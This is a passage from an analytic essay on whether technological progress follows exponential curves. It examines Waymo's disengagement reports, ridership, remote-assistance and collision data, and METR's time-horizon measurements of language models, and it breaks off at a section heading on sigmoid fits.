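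The table compares this exponential with two power laws fitted to the same four points. One starts in 2009, when Google began the project, and the other in 2014, when California's reporting rules took effect.

| Year | Reported | Exponential | Power law from 2009 | Power law from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13,000 | 23,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 31,000 | 19,000 |
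| 2023 | 17,000 | 330,000 | 104,000 | 35,000 |
| 2025 | 19,000 | 1,230,000 | 202,000 | 47,000 |

All three curves gave tolerable predictions for two years and then failed. By 2025 the exponential overestimated miles per disengagement by a factor of 64, the power law from 2009 by a factor of about 10, and the power law from 2014 by a factor of 2.5. If the exponential had held, Waymo would have had about three disengagements in its 3.3 million test miles in 2025. It reported 174, and chance can't explain the gap.

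The power law from 2014 fitted the four early points best, with less than half the exponential's squared error on the log scale. But with so few points, its Akaike criterion was only about 3 lower than the exponential's, which is too small a difference to rule out the exponential.

Much of the exponential forecast also depended on a single year. Waymo's figure quadrupled between 2015 and 2016, then took two years to double. An exponential based on the data from 2016 to 2018 has a doubling time of 22 months and predicts 159,000 miles for 2025. Dropping 2015 cuts the forecast by a factor of about eight, but the new forecast is still eight times too high.

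The test clearly rejects the claim that miles per disengagement kept doubling about once a year. The two power laws did better because their growth slows, but neither allows for the 42% fall between 2020 and 2023. A logistic curve could match a plateau around 20,000 miles, but its ceiling would be misleading if the measure levelled off while Waymo's software kept improving.

The fall in Waymo's miles per disengagement may not mean that its software got worse. In August 2023 California approved the company's driverless taxi service throughout San Francisco, though its miles per disengagement that year were well below the 2020 figure. It would be odd for Waymo to take drivers out of its cars if the software had really become 42% less reliable.

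### How the measure can stall while the software improves

Needless takeovers can put a ceiling on the measure. Suppose safety drivers take over unnecessarily once every 25,000 miles and the company reports every case. The reported figure can then never exceed 25,000, however good the software becomes:

| Miles between necessary takeovers | Reported miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | 12,500 |
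| 250,000 | 22,700 |
| 2,500,000 | 24,800 |

In this example, software that becomes a hundred times more reliable only doubles the reported figure.

Waymo's 2023 data fit this explanation. Safety drivers started 191 of the 212 disengagements, and the software started only 21, or one every 175,000 miles. But drivers may also take over when the car is about to make a mistake that the software has not noticed. Waymo's simulator replays should remove some of the harmless cases from the count, though Robohub believed in 2019 that Waymo's necessary takeovers were much rarer than the reports suggested.

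Miles per disengagement can fall even as the software improves, if the company shifts its testing to harder routes. Suppose a car disengages every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and every 2,000 miles downtown, and the company does a tenth of its testing downtown. It reports about 10,500 miles per disengagement. The next year the software is twice as reliable on both kinds of road, but the company does half of its testing downtown, so the reported figure falls to about 7,300.

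This kind of shift is likely once commercial service begins, because a company has little reason to keep testing with safety drivers in places where it already runs without them. The remaining tests will tend to involve new cities, vehicles or software, where disengagements are more frequent. An average over all roads can also hide a problem on one kind of road. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

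Nuro's results show how hard it is to tell why a disengagement rate changed. The company drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements in 2024 and 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements in 2025, so its average distance per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646 miles. The counts are too large for chance to explain the change. Consumer Watchdog treats the fall as evidence that Nuro's technology is not ready. However, Nuro was then preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. A new vehicle, busier streets or more cautious drivers could each triple the disengagement rate, even if the software was no worse than the year before.

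Zoox's fall from 177,602 to 60,682 miles per disengagement is less certain. If its true rate had been the same in both years, chance would have produced a split of its 24 disengagements at least this favourable to 2023 about 3% of the time.

Test conditions probably explain part of Waymo's shortfall, but how much is unclear. For test conditions to explain all of it under the fitted exponential, the same software would have to disengage 64 times as often under 2025 conditions as under 2018 conditions. Harder routes alone seem unlikely to cause such a large increase, but needless takeovers could, because their effect grows as the software improves. The reports would also look much the same if Waymo's progress had slowed.

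### Four models of two years of data

Hong and colleagues looked for a trend in much finer detail. They used individual disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019 for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI, a company founded in 2016. In their model, the number of disengagements expected from a car on a given day is

λ(t) × miles driven that day, in thousands

Here λ(t) is the rate per 1,000 miles, and t is the number of days since the start of the data. Adjusting for mileage keeps a company from looking worse just because it drives more.

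They compared three formulas for λ(t) that engineers use for software failures. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of several joined pieces. Each formula implies a different kind of growth in miles per disengagement, which is 1,000/λ(t):

| Model | How the rate falls | Growth in miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | In proportion to 1/(1 + a·t) | Linear |
| Gompertz | Eventually by a constant percentage per day | Eventually exponential |
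| Weibull, with exponent c below 1 | Eventually almost as e^(−b·t^c) | Slower than exponential, but eventually faster than any power law |
| Spline | Any pattern | Any pattern |

The comparison therefore gives direct evidence on whether progress was exponential. The next table shows how much worse each model scores on the Akaike criterion than the best model for that company.

| Company | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
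|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Cruise | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Zoox | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

For Waymo, linear and eventually exponential growth fit almost equally well, with scores only 0.1 apart, so the 2.7 million miles of driving provide almost no evidence about which is right. For Cruise, the Gompertz model scores 3.9 points better than the linear one, which is moderate evidence that growth was faster than linear. But it scores less than a point better than the Weibull model, so the data can't establish that the growth was exponential.

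The Weibull model is the best of the three formulas for Pony AI. Its exponent c is about 0.63, which implies slower than exponential growth, but the 95% range of 0.38 to 1.04 includes exponential growth (c = 1). For Zoox, the best formula reduces to a constant rate, which means no improvement.

The spline does much better than the smooth formulas for Waymo and Pony AI, which suggests that their rates moved up and down in ways that none of those formulas can fit. A new software version or a change of routes could cause this. Pony AI's starting rate of about 10 per 1,000 miles is highly uncertain, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

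Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. In their fitted curves, Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05 and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1. They had no information on speed, road type or vehicle model, so they could not separate the effect of better software from that of easier driving.

Later reports test the Gompertz curve for Waymo. Extended beyond its data, the curve predicts about 25,000 miles per disengagement for 2020, not far below the reported 29,945. But it predicts roughly 300,000 for 2023 and 2 million for 2025. A model based on hundreds of dated events therefore failed much as the exponential fitted to four annual figures did. The extra detail made the estimate of the recent rate more certain, but it could not show how long the improvement would last.

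### The 2026 reanalysis

Pan, Hong and Xie reanalysed the same data in a simpler form in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026). They took the cleaned files from DR-AIR, a public collection of AI reliability data that Zheng, Clark and colleagues introduced in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and assumed that the disengagement rate changes by a constant percentage each month.

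They also found that the monthly counts varied more than independent random events would, so they widened the margins of error. The variance was about twice the expected level for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or the routes changed. The last two columns of the table below convert their estimates into doubling times.

| Company | Monthly change in disengagement rate | Doubling time of miles per disengagement | 95% range |
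|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 33 months | 13 months to no improvement |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 10 months | 7 to 14 months |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 5 months | 3 to 11 months |
| Zoox | +0.8% | None | 19 months to no improvement |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved per mile. For Waymo, the wider margin of error includes the possibility of no change, and Pan and colleagues conclude that "the honest action is to keep monitoring rather than to report progress." Their conclusion is more cautious than the earlier study's, although both used the same events.

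The 12.6-month doubling time from Waymo's first four reports falls just outside the range for these two years, so by the end of 2019 there was some evidence that the early pace had not lasted. But in the next report, miles per disengagement more than doubled to 29,945, and a forecaster might reasonably have taken that as a return to the old trend.

The reanalysis cannot test whether progress was exponential, because it assumes a constant percentage change. A weakness in the underlying data also makes its doubling times less reliable. Pan and colleagues warn that disengagement counts miss dangerous behaviour when the safety driver doesn't take over, so a company's figure can improve because its drivers have become less alert.

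## Rides and miles driven without a driver

The disengagement reports left out Waymo's commercial driving, but two other public sources cover it. Waymo announces milestones for its whole service, and it files quarterly data on rides, miles and incidents with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services in the state. Both mainly measure use, though the filings contain two rates that may reflect reliability.

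### Weekly rides across the country

Waymo gave under 1 million rides in 2023 and 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies. Waymo's own *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) puts the 2025 total at 15 million. Even at a generous 600,000 rides a week throughout 2026, the year's total would be about 31 million, so annual growth has slowed from roughly fourfold to about double.

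Weekly figures show the slowdown in more detail. According to TechCrunch's *Waymo's skyrocketing ridership in one chart*, Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. That is 3.3 doublings in 22 months, or one every 6.6 months. At that pace, Waymo would give about 1.3 million rides a week in December 2026.

The milestones in between show that the doubling time for weekly rides rose from 3 months to 6 and then to 11. *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) reported more than 100,000 weekly rides in August 2024, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 250,000 for April 2025.

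These milestones are minimums, and some were out of date when Waymo repeated them. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (February 2026) mentions more than 400,000 weekly rides, although Waymo had told the CPUC on January 28 that it was giving more than 450,000. An error of that size could not make a steady doubling time appear to nearly quadruple.

Waymo's own target was below the trend line. In December 2025 the company said it was on a path to 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. It was providing about 450,000 a week that month, so rides would have to double every 10.4 months to reach the target.

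### Conflicting figures for autumn 2026

In November 2026 Waymo still gave its volume as more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That figure has barely changed since March, but ridership may have grown, because Waymo announces only round numbers and can grow for months before announcing a new one. Its parent, Alphabet, gave no weekly figure in its July or October earnings calls.

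The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000. It points out that Waymo's fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles in June to 4,488 in November and that weekly driverless miles rose by about half.

Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, equivalent to about 920,000 rides a week. Herger started with 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had just under a third of Waymo's cars, and scaled up to the whole fleet. But 1.4 million is close to the figure for all of California, which The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* puts at a rate of 1.37 million a month for June.

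Herger's fleet table is a better basis for the same calculation. California had at least 2,100 of about 3,800 cars, or 55%. Hubbard's September count for the state works out to 357,000 rides a week. If cars elsewhere gave as many rides each, the national total would be about 650,000 a week. The total would be lower if cars in newly opened cities gave fewer rides, so FutureSearch's range looks reasonable.

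The next table compares this range with three curves through the figures for May 2024 and March 2026. The power law starts in August 2023, when the CPUC approved Waymo's paid driverless service in San Francisco. The December 2025 figure is from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The lower figure for January 2025 is from the Los Angeles Times (2025). The higher one is Sacra's figure for early 2025. All figures are in thousands of rides a week.

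| Month | Reported or estimated | Exponential | Power law | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| August 2024 | 100 | 68 | 85 | 111 |
| January 2025 | 150–200 | 115 | 163 | 214 |
| April 2025 | 250 | 158 | 221 | 275 |
| December 2025 | 450 | 366 | 414 | 439 |
| March 2026 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| November 2026 | 550–700 | 1,155 | 767 | 664 |

The exponential is too low at every milestone between the two endpoints and at least 65% too high in November 2026. Both errors are typical of an exponential fitted to growth whose percentage rate is falling. The straight line gives the best forecast for November, while the power law is slightly too high. A forecaster could have seen from the doubling times in March that the exponential was a poor choice.

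Waymo is very unlikely to reach 1 million weekly rides by the end of December. It would have to add at least 300,000 in about six weeks, at a time when it has suspended freeway rides nationwide, recalled 4,488 vehicles and briefly stopped Bay Area service because of storms. FutureSearch expects the next official figure to be about 650,000.

### Driverless miles

Waymo's cumulative total of driverless miles seems to have grown more steadily. It was 127 million through September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), 170.7 million by the end of 2025 (Chowdhry, *Waymo*, 2026), and more than 270 million through June 2026 (Sataua). The total doubled in a little over eight months.

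Weekly miles grew slowly during the winter and quickly from the summer. This is hard to see in the cumulative total, which keeps rising even if the fleet drives the same distance every week. The differences between these totals imply about 3.4 million miles a week in the last quarter of 2025 and 3.8 million in the first half of 2026, an increase of 14%. In FutureSearch's figures, weekly miles then rise from 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November.

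### The slowdown in California

The CPUC data are better for studying the shape of growth, because Waymo has to file them whether or not the news is good. Comparing the same month each year also removes seasonal effects. In September 2025 Waymo gave about a million rides in the state, which the blogger Donnelly calculates was 182% more than a year before. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo's Deadheading and Utilization* puts growth over two years at 26-fold. With Hubbard's figure for 2026, this gives the following series:

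| September | Rides in the month | Growth over the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 40,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | about 360,000 | 9-fold | 4 months |
| 2025 | about 1,020,000 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| 2026 | 1,528,823 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |

The doubling time for rides in California has lengthened fivefold in two years, so growth has clearly been slower than exponential. Some of this slowdown was inevitable, because paid driverless service had only just begun in 2023 and almost any expansion would have multiplied the small number of rides.

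A logistic curve through the last three values levels off at about 1.7 million rides a month, but this ceiling mostly reflects the recent slowdown. Demand is unlikely to run out at that level. Donnelly notes that Uber and Lyft together provide about 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, so Waymo's record month was about 6% of their volume.

Growth slowed further in 2026. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data* shows that ride requests rose 40% in the last quarter of 2025, and Waymo fulfilled about 3.7 million of them. Two quarters later, rides were only 13% higher, at 4.2 million, and in the third quarter of 2026 they fell to 4.08 million.

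Weekly rides peaked at 330,400 in April, then fell to about 315,000 in May and June. May still set a record for monthly rides because it is a day longer than April. Weekly rides averaged about 288,000 in July and August, then jumped to 357,000 in September. Hubbard points out that September was only 8% above the April peak. At that pace, rides would take almost four years to double.

*The freeway pause.* On May 21, 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to Tolomia (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a defect that let Waymo's cars drive into freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually from late July. The pause probably explains much of the summer dip in weekly rides. Many longer trips take more time without freeways, which makes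 them less attractive, and average trip length in California fell slightly in June. The September rebound also fits this explanation. But the pause cannot explain the earlier slowdown, because growth had already slowed in the first quarter and weekly rides peaked in April.

*Delayed permits.* To expand its paid service, Waymo needs approval from the DMV and then from the CPUC. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates:

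| Expansion | DMV approval | Waymo's CPUC filing | CPUC approval | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

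Waymo caused part of the last delay by waiting 68 days to file, when it had previously taken 8 or 9. Until August the company could not open the new areas or, as Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) explains, charge for rides in its new Ojai vehicle. The delay is a plausible reason for slower growth from late 2025, because new territory had helped growth before. But a missing permit does not make rides fall in areas already open. The approval also cannot account for much of September's record. San Diego opened that month with only dozens of cars, which would add several thousand rides a week, while the total rose by about 69,000.

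A shortage of cars in California is unlikely to explain the third-quarter figures, because Waymo's miles in the state rose by 18% and its miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%. Waymo did expand from 11 cities in April to 15 by late October, and it could not use the cars it sent to Denver or Tampa in Los Angeles. Outsiders cannot directly test whether this left California short of cars, because the company does not publish its fleet by city and month.

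The increase in unassigned miles could mean that the fleet outgrew demand at current prices. It could also come from preparing new territory, or from cars being badly placed while freeways reopened. Waymo fulfilled about 95% of requests in every quarter of 2025, but this is a poor measure of unmet demand, because people who see a long wait or a high price may never send a request. The 24% jump in September is evidence against saturation in the existing areas.

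The fourth-quarter filing may not settle the matter, because it will cover both the first full quarter with the new permit, which should increase rides, and a second freeway pause, which should reduce them. After the DMV's freeway ban in November, the company stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A clearer test would be a later quarter in which the freeways are open again and the new areas have had time to grow.

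### How S-curves in cities add up

National rides can grow exponentially even if every city follows an S-curve. Suppose Waymo opens twice as many cities each year as it did the year before. A year from now there will be twice as many cities in their first year of service, twice as many in their second year, and so on. The national total will therefore double every year, whatever the shape of each city's curve.

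In the example below, every city has 10,000 weekly rides in its first year, 40,000 in its second, 80,000 in its third and 100,000 from then on. The columns differ only in how many cities open each year. In the first column, one city opens in year 1, and the number of openings doubles every year after that. The totals are in thousands of rides a week.

| Year | Openings double every year | Four openings every year | Openings double, then stop after year 3 |
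|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| 3 | 200 | 520 | 200 |
| 4 | 500 | 920 | 420 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,320 | 620 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 1,720 | 700 |

If the number of openings doubles each year, total rides soon grow slightly more than twofold a year, even though the first city stops growing in year 4. If the number of openings stays constant, growth looks explosive at first but becomes linear, adding 400,000 rides a year. In the last column, the company opens no new cities after year 3, but rides still more than double in year 4 because ridership in the newest cities is still growing. Someone watching the national total would not see that expansion had ended until a year or two later.

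In Ge and colleagues' account of language models, the effects of the S-curves multiply, so a regular supply of new ones can sustain exponential growth. Rides in different cities add up instead, so a regular supply of new cities produces only linear growth. Waymo's rides can keep growing exponentially only if the combined size of the markets it opens each year also grows exponentially.

Waymo does not publish rides by city, but the California filings allow a rough split of the national figures. CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025) gives 876,000 rides in the state for May 2025, or about 198,000 a week. Subtracting California from the national milestones and from FutureSearch's range gives the following weekly rides:

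| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 198,000 | 330,000 | 357,000 |
| Other states | about 50,000 | about 170,000 | 190,000–340,000 |
| National total | 250,000 | 500,000 | 550,000–700,000 |

Between the two springs, rides outside California more than tripled, while rides in California grew by two-thirds. The figures for other states are uncertain because they depend on rounded numbers from announcements, but rounding alone can't explain such a large difference. Newer markets kept the national total growing quickly after growth slowed in California, the oldest large market.

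Whether this can continue depends on the size of the markets Waymo has yet to enter. Waymo had 10 cities in March 2026 and 15 in October, and Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that another 15 are next. But the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix still had over two-thirds of the cars in Herger's table, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each. Fifteen more cities with fleets that small would add far less than the first three did.

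### Deployment as a proxy for capability

From January 2025 to March 2026, Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 vehicles to over 3,000, while weekly rides roughly tripled. Most of the growth in rides came from adding cars. The company raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October to keep expanding. A competitor with equally good software but less money would grow much more slowly.

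Regulators can also change deployment overnight. On August 14, 2026, the area in which Waymo could charge for rides expanded from 5 counties to 18, but its software was no better than the day before. Ride counts can also rise despite a weakness. Waymo passed 500,000 weekly rides in March, two months before problems with construction zones forced it off the freeways.

In California, rides fell while miles rose in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because the share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. The average ride also lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25, so miles with a rider aboard rose by about 5%. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2025) uses the same filings but counts each passenger's miles separately. Three people on a five-mile ride add 15 miles, so the total can rise just because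 more people travel together.

Before this, the empty share had been falling, from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025, according to The Driverless Digest. Rides grow faster than miles when the empty share falls and more slowly when it rises. Both can happen without any change in how well the cars drive.

Revenue is also an unreliable guide to capability. Hong reports that revenue at Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, rose only 8% in the year to the third quarter, while California rides rose 53%. The division also sells internet services, and revenue from those may have fallen.

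Deployment gives a minimum estimate of capability. A company could not send driverless cars millions of miles a week through busy cities if they often crashed or got stuck. But once the cars are good enough for regulators and riders, growth in deployment is weak evidence that they are still improving.

### Remote assistance

The CPUC filings also record how often Waymo's cars need help. When a car meets a situation it cannot handle, it contacts a remote worker, who looks at the car's surroundings and may suggest a route but does not steer. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter.

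That is one stop every 206 miles, compared with one disengagement every 19,234 miles in Waymo's 2025 test driving. The rates differ by a factor of 93 mainly because they measure different events. A car that stops to wait for advice has usually done nothing dangerous, and no safety driver has taken over.

The CPUC's rules define a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If Hubbard's count follows this definition, it leaves out every request that a remote worker answers quickly. It may also include stops in which the car didn't need help. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that knowing for certain whether a car needed help requires an expert review of each stop.

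A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 shows how much the count can depend on circumstances. Waymo's cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area in 11 hours. If the definitions match, that is almost as many as the whole state averaged per day in the third quarter of 2026. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

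Waymo later added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the number of stops and improves service. But a company could also reduce stops by making its cars less cautious or hiring more remote workers, and the filings would not distinguish these changes from better driving.

Chance has little effect on a rate based on so many stops. If reliability had doubled every 12.6 months, as Waymo's first four disengagement reports suggested, the rate would have fallen from 4.9 to about 4.2 in one quarter. It did not, so reliability on this measure did not improve that fast, unless harder conditions hid the improvement. That is possible, because the third quarter had more empty driving, newly approved territory and a gradual return to freeways. A single change between two quarters is compatible with any of the curves.

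### Collisions

Reported collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, even though Waymo drove 18% more miles. The rate fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters that the CPUC has published in this format. The CPUC counts any contact, however minor, including collisions that other drivers cause.

If collisions are independent, a drop this large is almost impossible by chance. Part of the drop could still come from the extra empty miles, because an empty car makes fewer stops per mile to pick up or drop off passengers. Many collisions happen at these stops, including 42% of those at California's five worst locations in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker.

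Counting collisions per ride reduces this problem, and the rate still fell by 29%. The earlier quarters, however, show no steady improvement:

| Quarter | Collisions per 100,000 rides |
|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 6.2 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 7.1 |
| Second, 2026 | 6.9 |
| Third, 2026 | 4.9 |

The series is too short to show the shape of the trend, even though each quarter's figure is fairly precise. If an exponential is fitted to the last two quarters' rates per mile, the distance between collisions doubles every four months, but the collision rate gets slightly worse if the fit uses the first three figures in this table. Even with all seven published quarters, a curve with a ceiling would need a squared error 86% lower than an exponential's to score better on the corrected Akaike criterion.

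Injury crashes are a more meaningful measure, and Waymo compares its own with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The Verge Today reports that Waymo's figures through December 2025 showed 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 92% fewer with serious injuries. Through June 2026, the figures were 82% and 95%. Since the figure for any injury did not change, Waymo's advantage over human drivers must have been about the same over the roughly 100 million miles it drove in between as over the earlier miles. The figure for serious injuries improved, but it is based on far fewer crashes.

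These averages also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. To see a trend, an analyst would need crash and mileage figures for each software version on the same kinds of road.

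## Language model benchmarks and the dispute over their curve

The shape of progress should be easier to see in language models than in Waymo's software, because researchers can give every model the same tasks but can't send every version of the software down the same roads. However, language models soon become too capable for their tests to measure, and the two main measures that avoid this problem, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have other weaknesses.

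### Scales that go past 100%

Exam designers dealt with the ceiling on percentage scores long ago, because a test that is too easy can't separate the best students. Their answer was *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

ln(odds of success) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose model A solves 90% of an easy benchmark and 10% of a hard one, so its odds of success are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. Model B solves 50% of the hard benchmark, so its odds there are 1 to 1, nine times A's. If both benchmarks have the same slope, B's odds on the easy one should also be nine times A's, or 81 to 1, a score of 98.8%. Going from 90% to 98.8% on the easy benchmark therefore counts as the same gain in ability as going from 10% to 50% on the hard one. Ability can keep rising on this scale as long as researchers add harder tests.

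The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and four co-authors introduced in 2025, uses this theory to put scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine very different benchmarks because it is not tied to anything outside the tests, but that this also makes its points hard to interpret. If the index rises by the same number of points every year, the odds of success on a given task grow exponentially, but a manager can't work out from this how much more work the model can do.

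The time horizon measures ability in familiar terms, by how long a task takes a human expert. This requires tasks on which humans have been timed, and such tasks become very expensive as they get longer.

### How METR gets from tasks to a trend

METR estimates the trend in four steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no reliable time and uses an expert's estimate.
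2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each AI model, METR fits a curve in which the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. The 50% time horizon is h, the length at which the odds are even. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).
4. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

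The logistic curve in the third step describes how one model's success varies with task length. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows a logistic curve. The method uses release dates only in the fourth step, so it doesn't force the trend to look exponential.

With β = 1, the formula gives the following success rates:

| Time horizon | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
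|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 94% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 98% | 80% |

The horizon grows fourfold in every row, while the score on 15-minute tasks flattens.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, and an engineer who already knows the code would often be faster.

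### Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
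| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure in the last column combines old and new estimates, because METR kept its original estimates for models released before 2023. The three periods also overlap, so the most recent models help shorten the doubling time in every row.

Growth since 2024 has been more than twice as fast as the long-run average. This could reflect either a slow exponential followed by a faster one or gradual acceleration. The trend does not appear to be slowing.

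The choice of tasks strongly affects the measured pace of progress. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5, though neither model had changed. Between these two models, the horizon doubled every 159 days on the original tasks and every 109 days on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and regards the revised suite as better.

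In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the third step. A penalty in its software had made every success curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The correction matters little for the trend. If the latest horizon fell by 20% and the earlier ones stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days, measured over two years, would become about 93 days.

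### The ceiling of May 2026

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024, the gap between the two ends of that interval equals eight months to a year of progress.

METR's test suite no longer had enough hard tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The revised suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and people had completed just five of the 31 under timed conditions.

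With so little data on long tasks, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve, which depends on the easy tasks. METR gives an example in a note on its modelling assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the results were now better. The original horizon was longer because the failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks.

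The interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider than the one for Mythos Preview, at 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR then had to judge new models by other means. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It considered the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, but this is a weak finding because a model well above the trend might also have produced such results. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

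In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the two January figures of 131 and 89 days. Because the tasks changed again, dividing the new horizon by the old ones would not give a reliable growth rate.

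The update also included tasks that are hard to grade automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore describes tasks with a checkable answer. No comparable series exists yet for tasks that require judgement, so the shape of their trend is unknown.

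### A sigmoid that levels off at three to four hours

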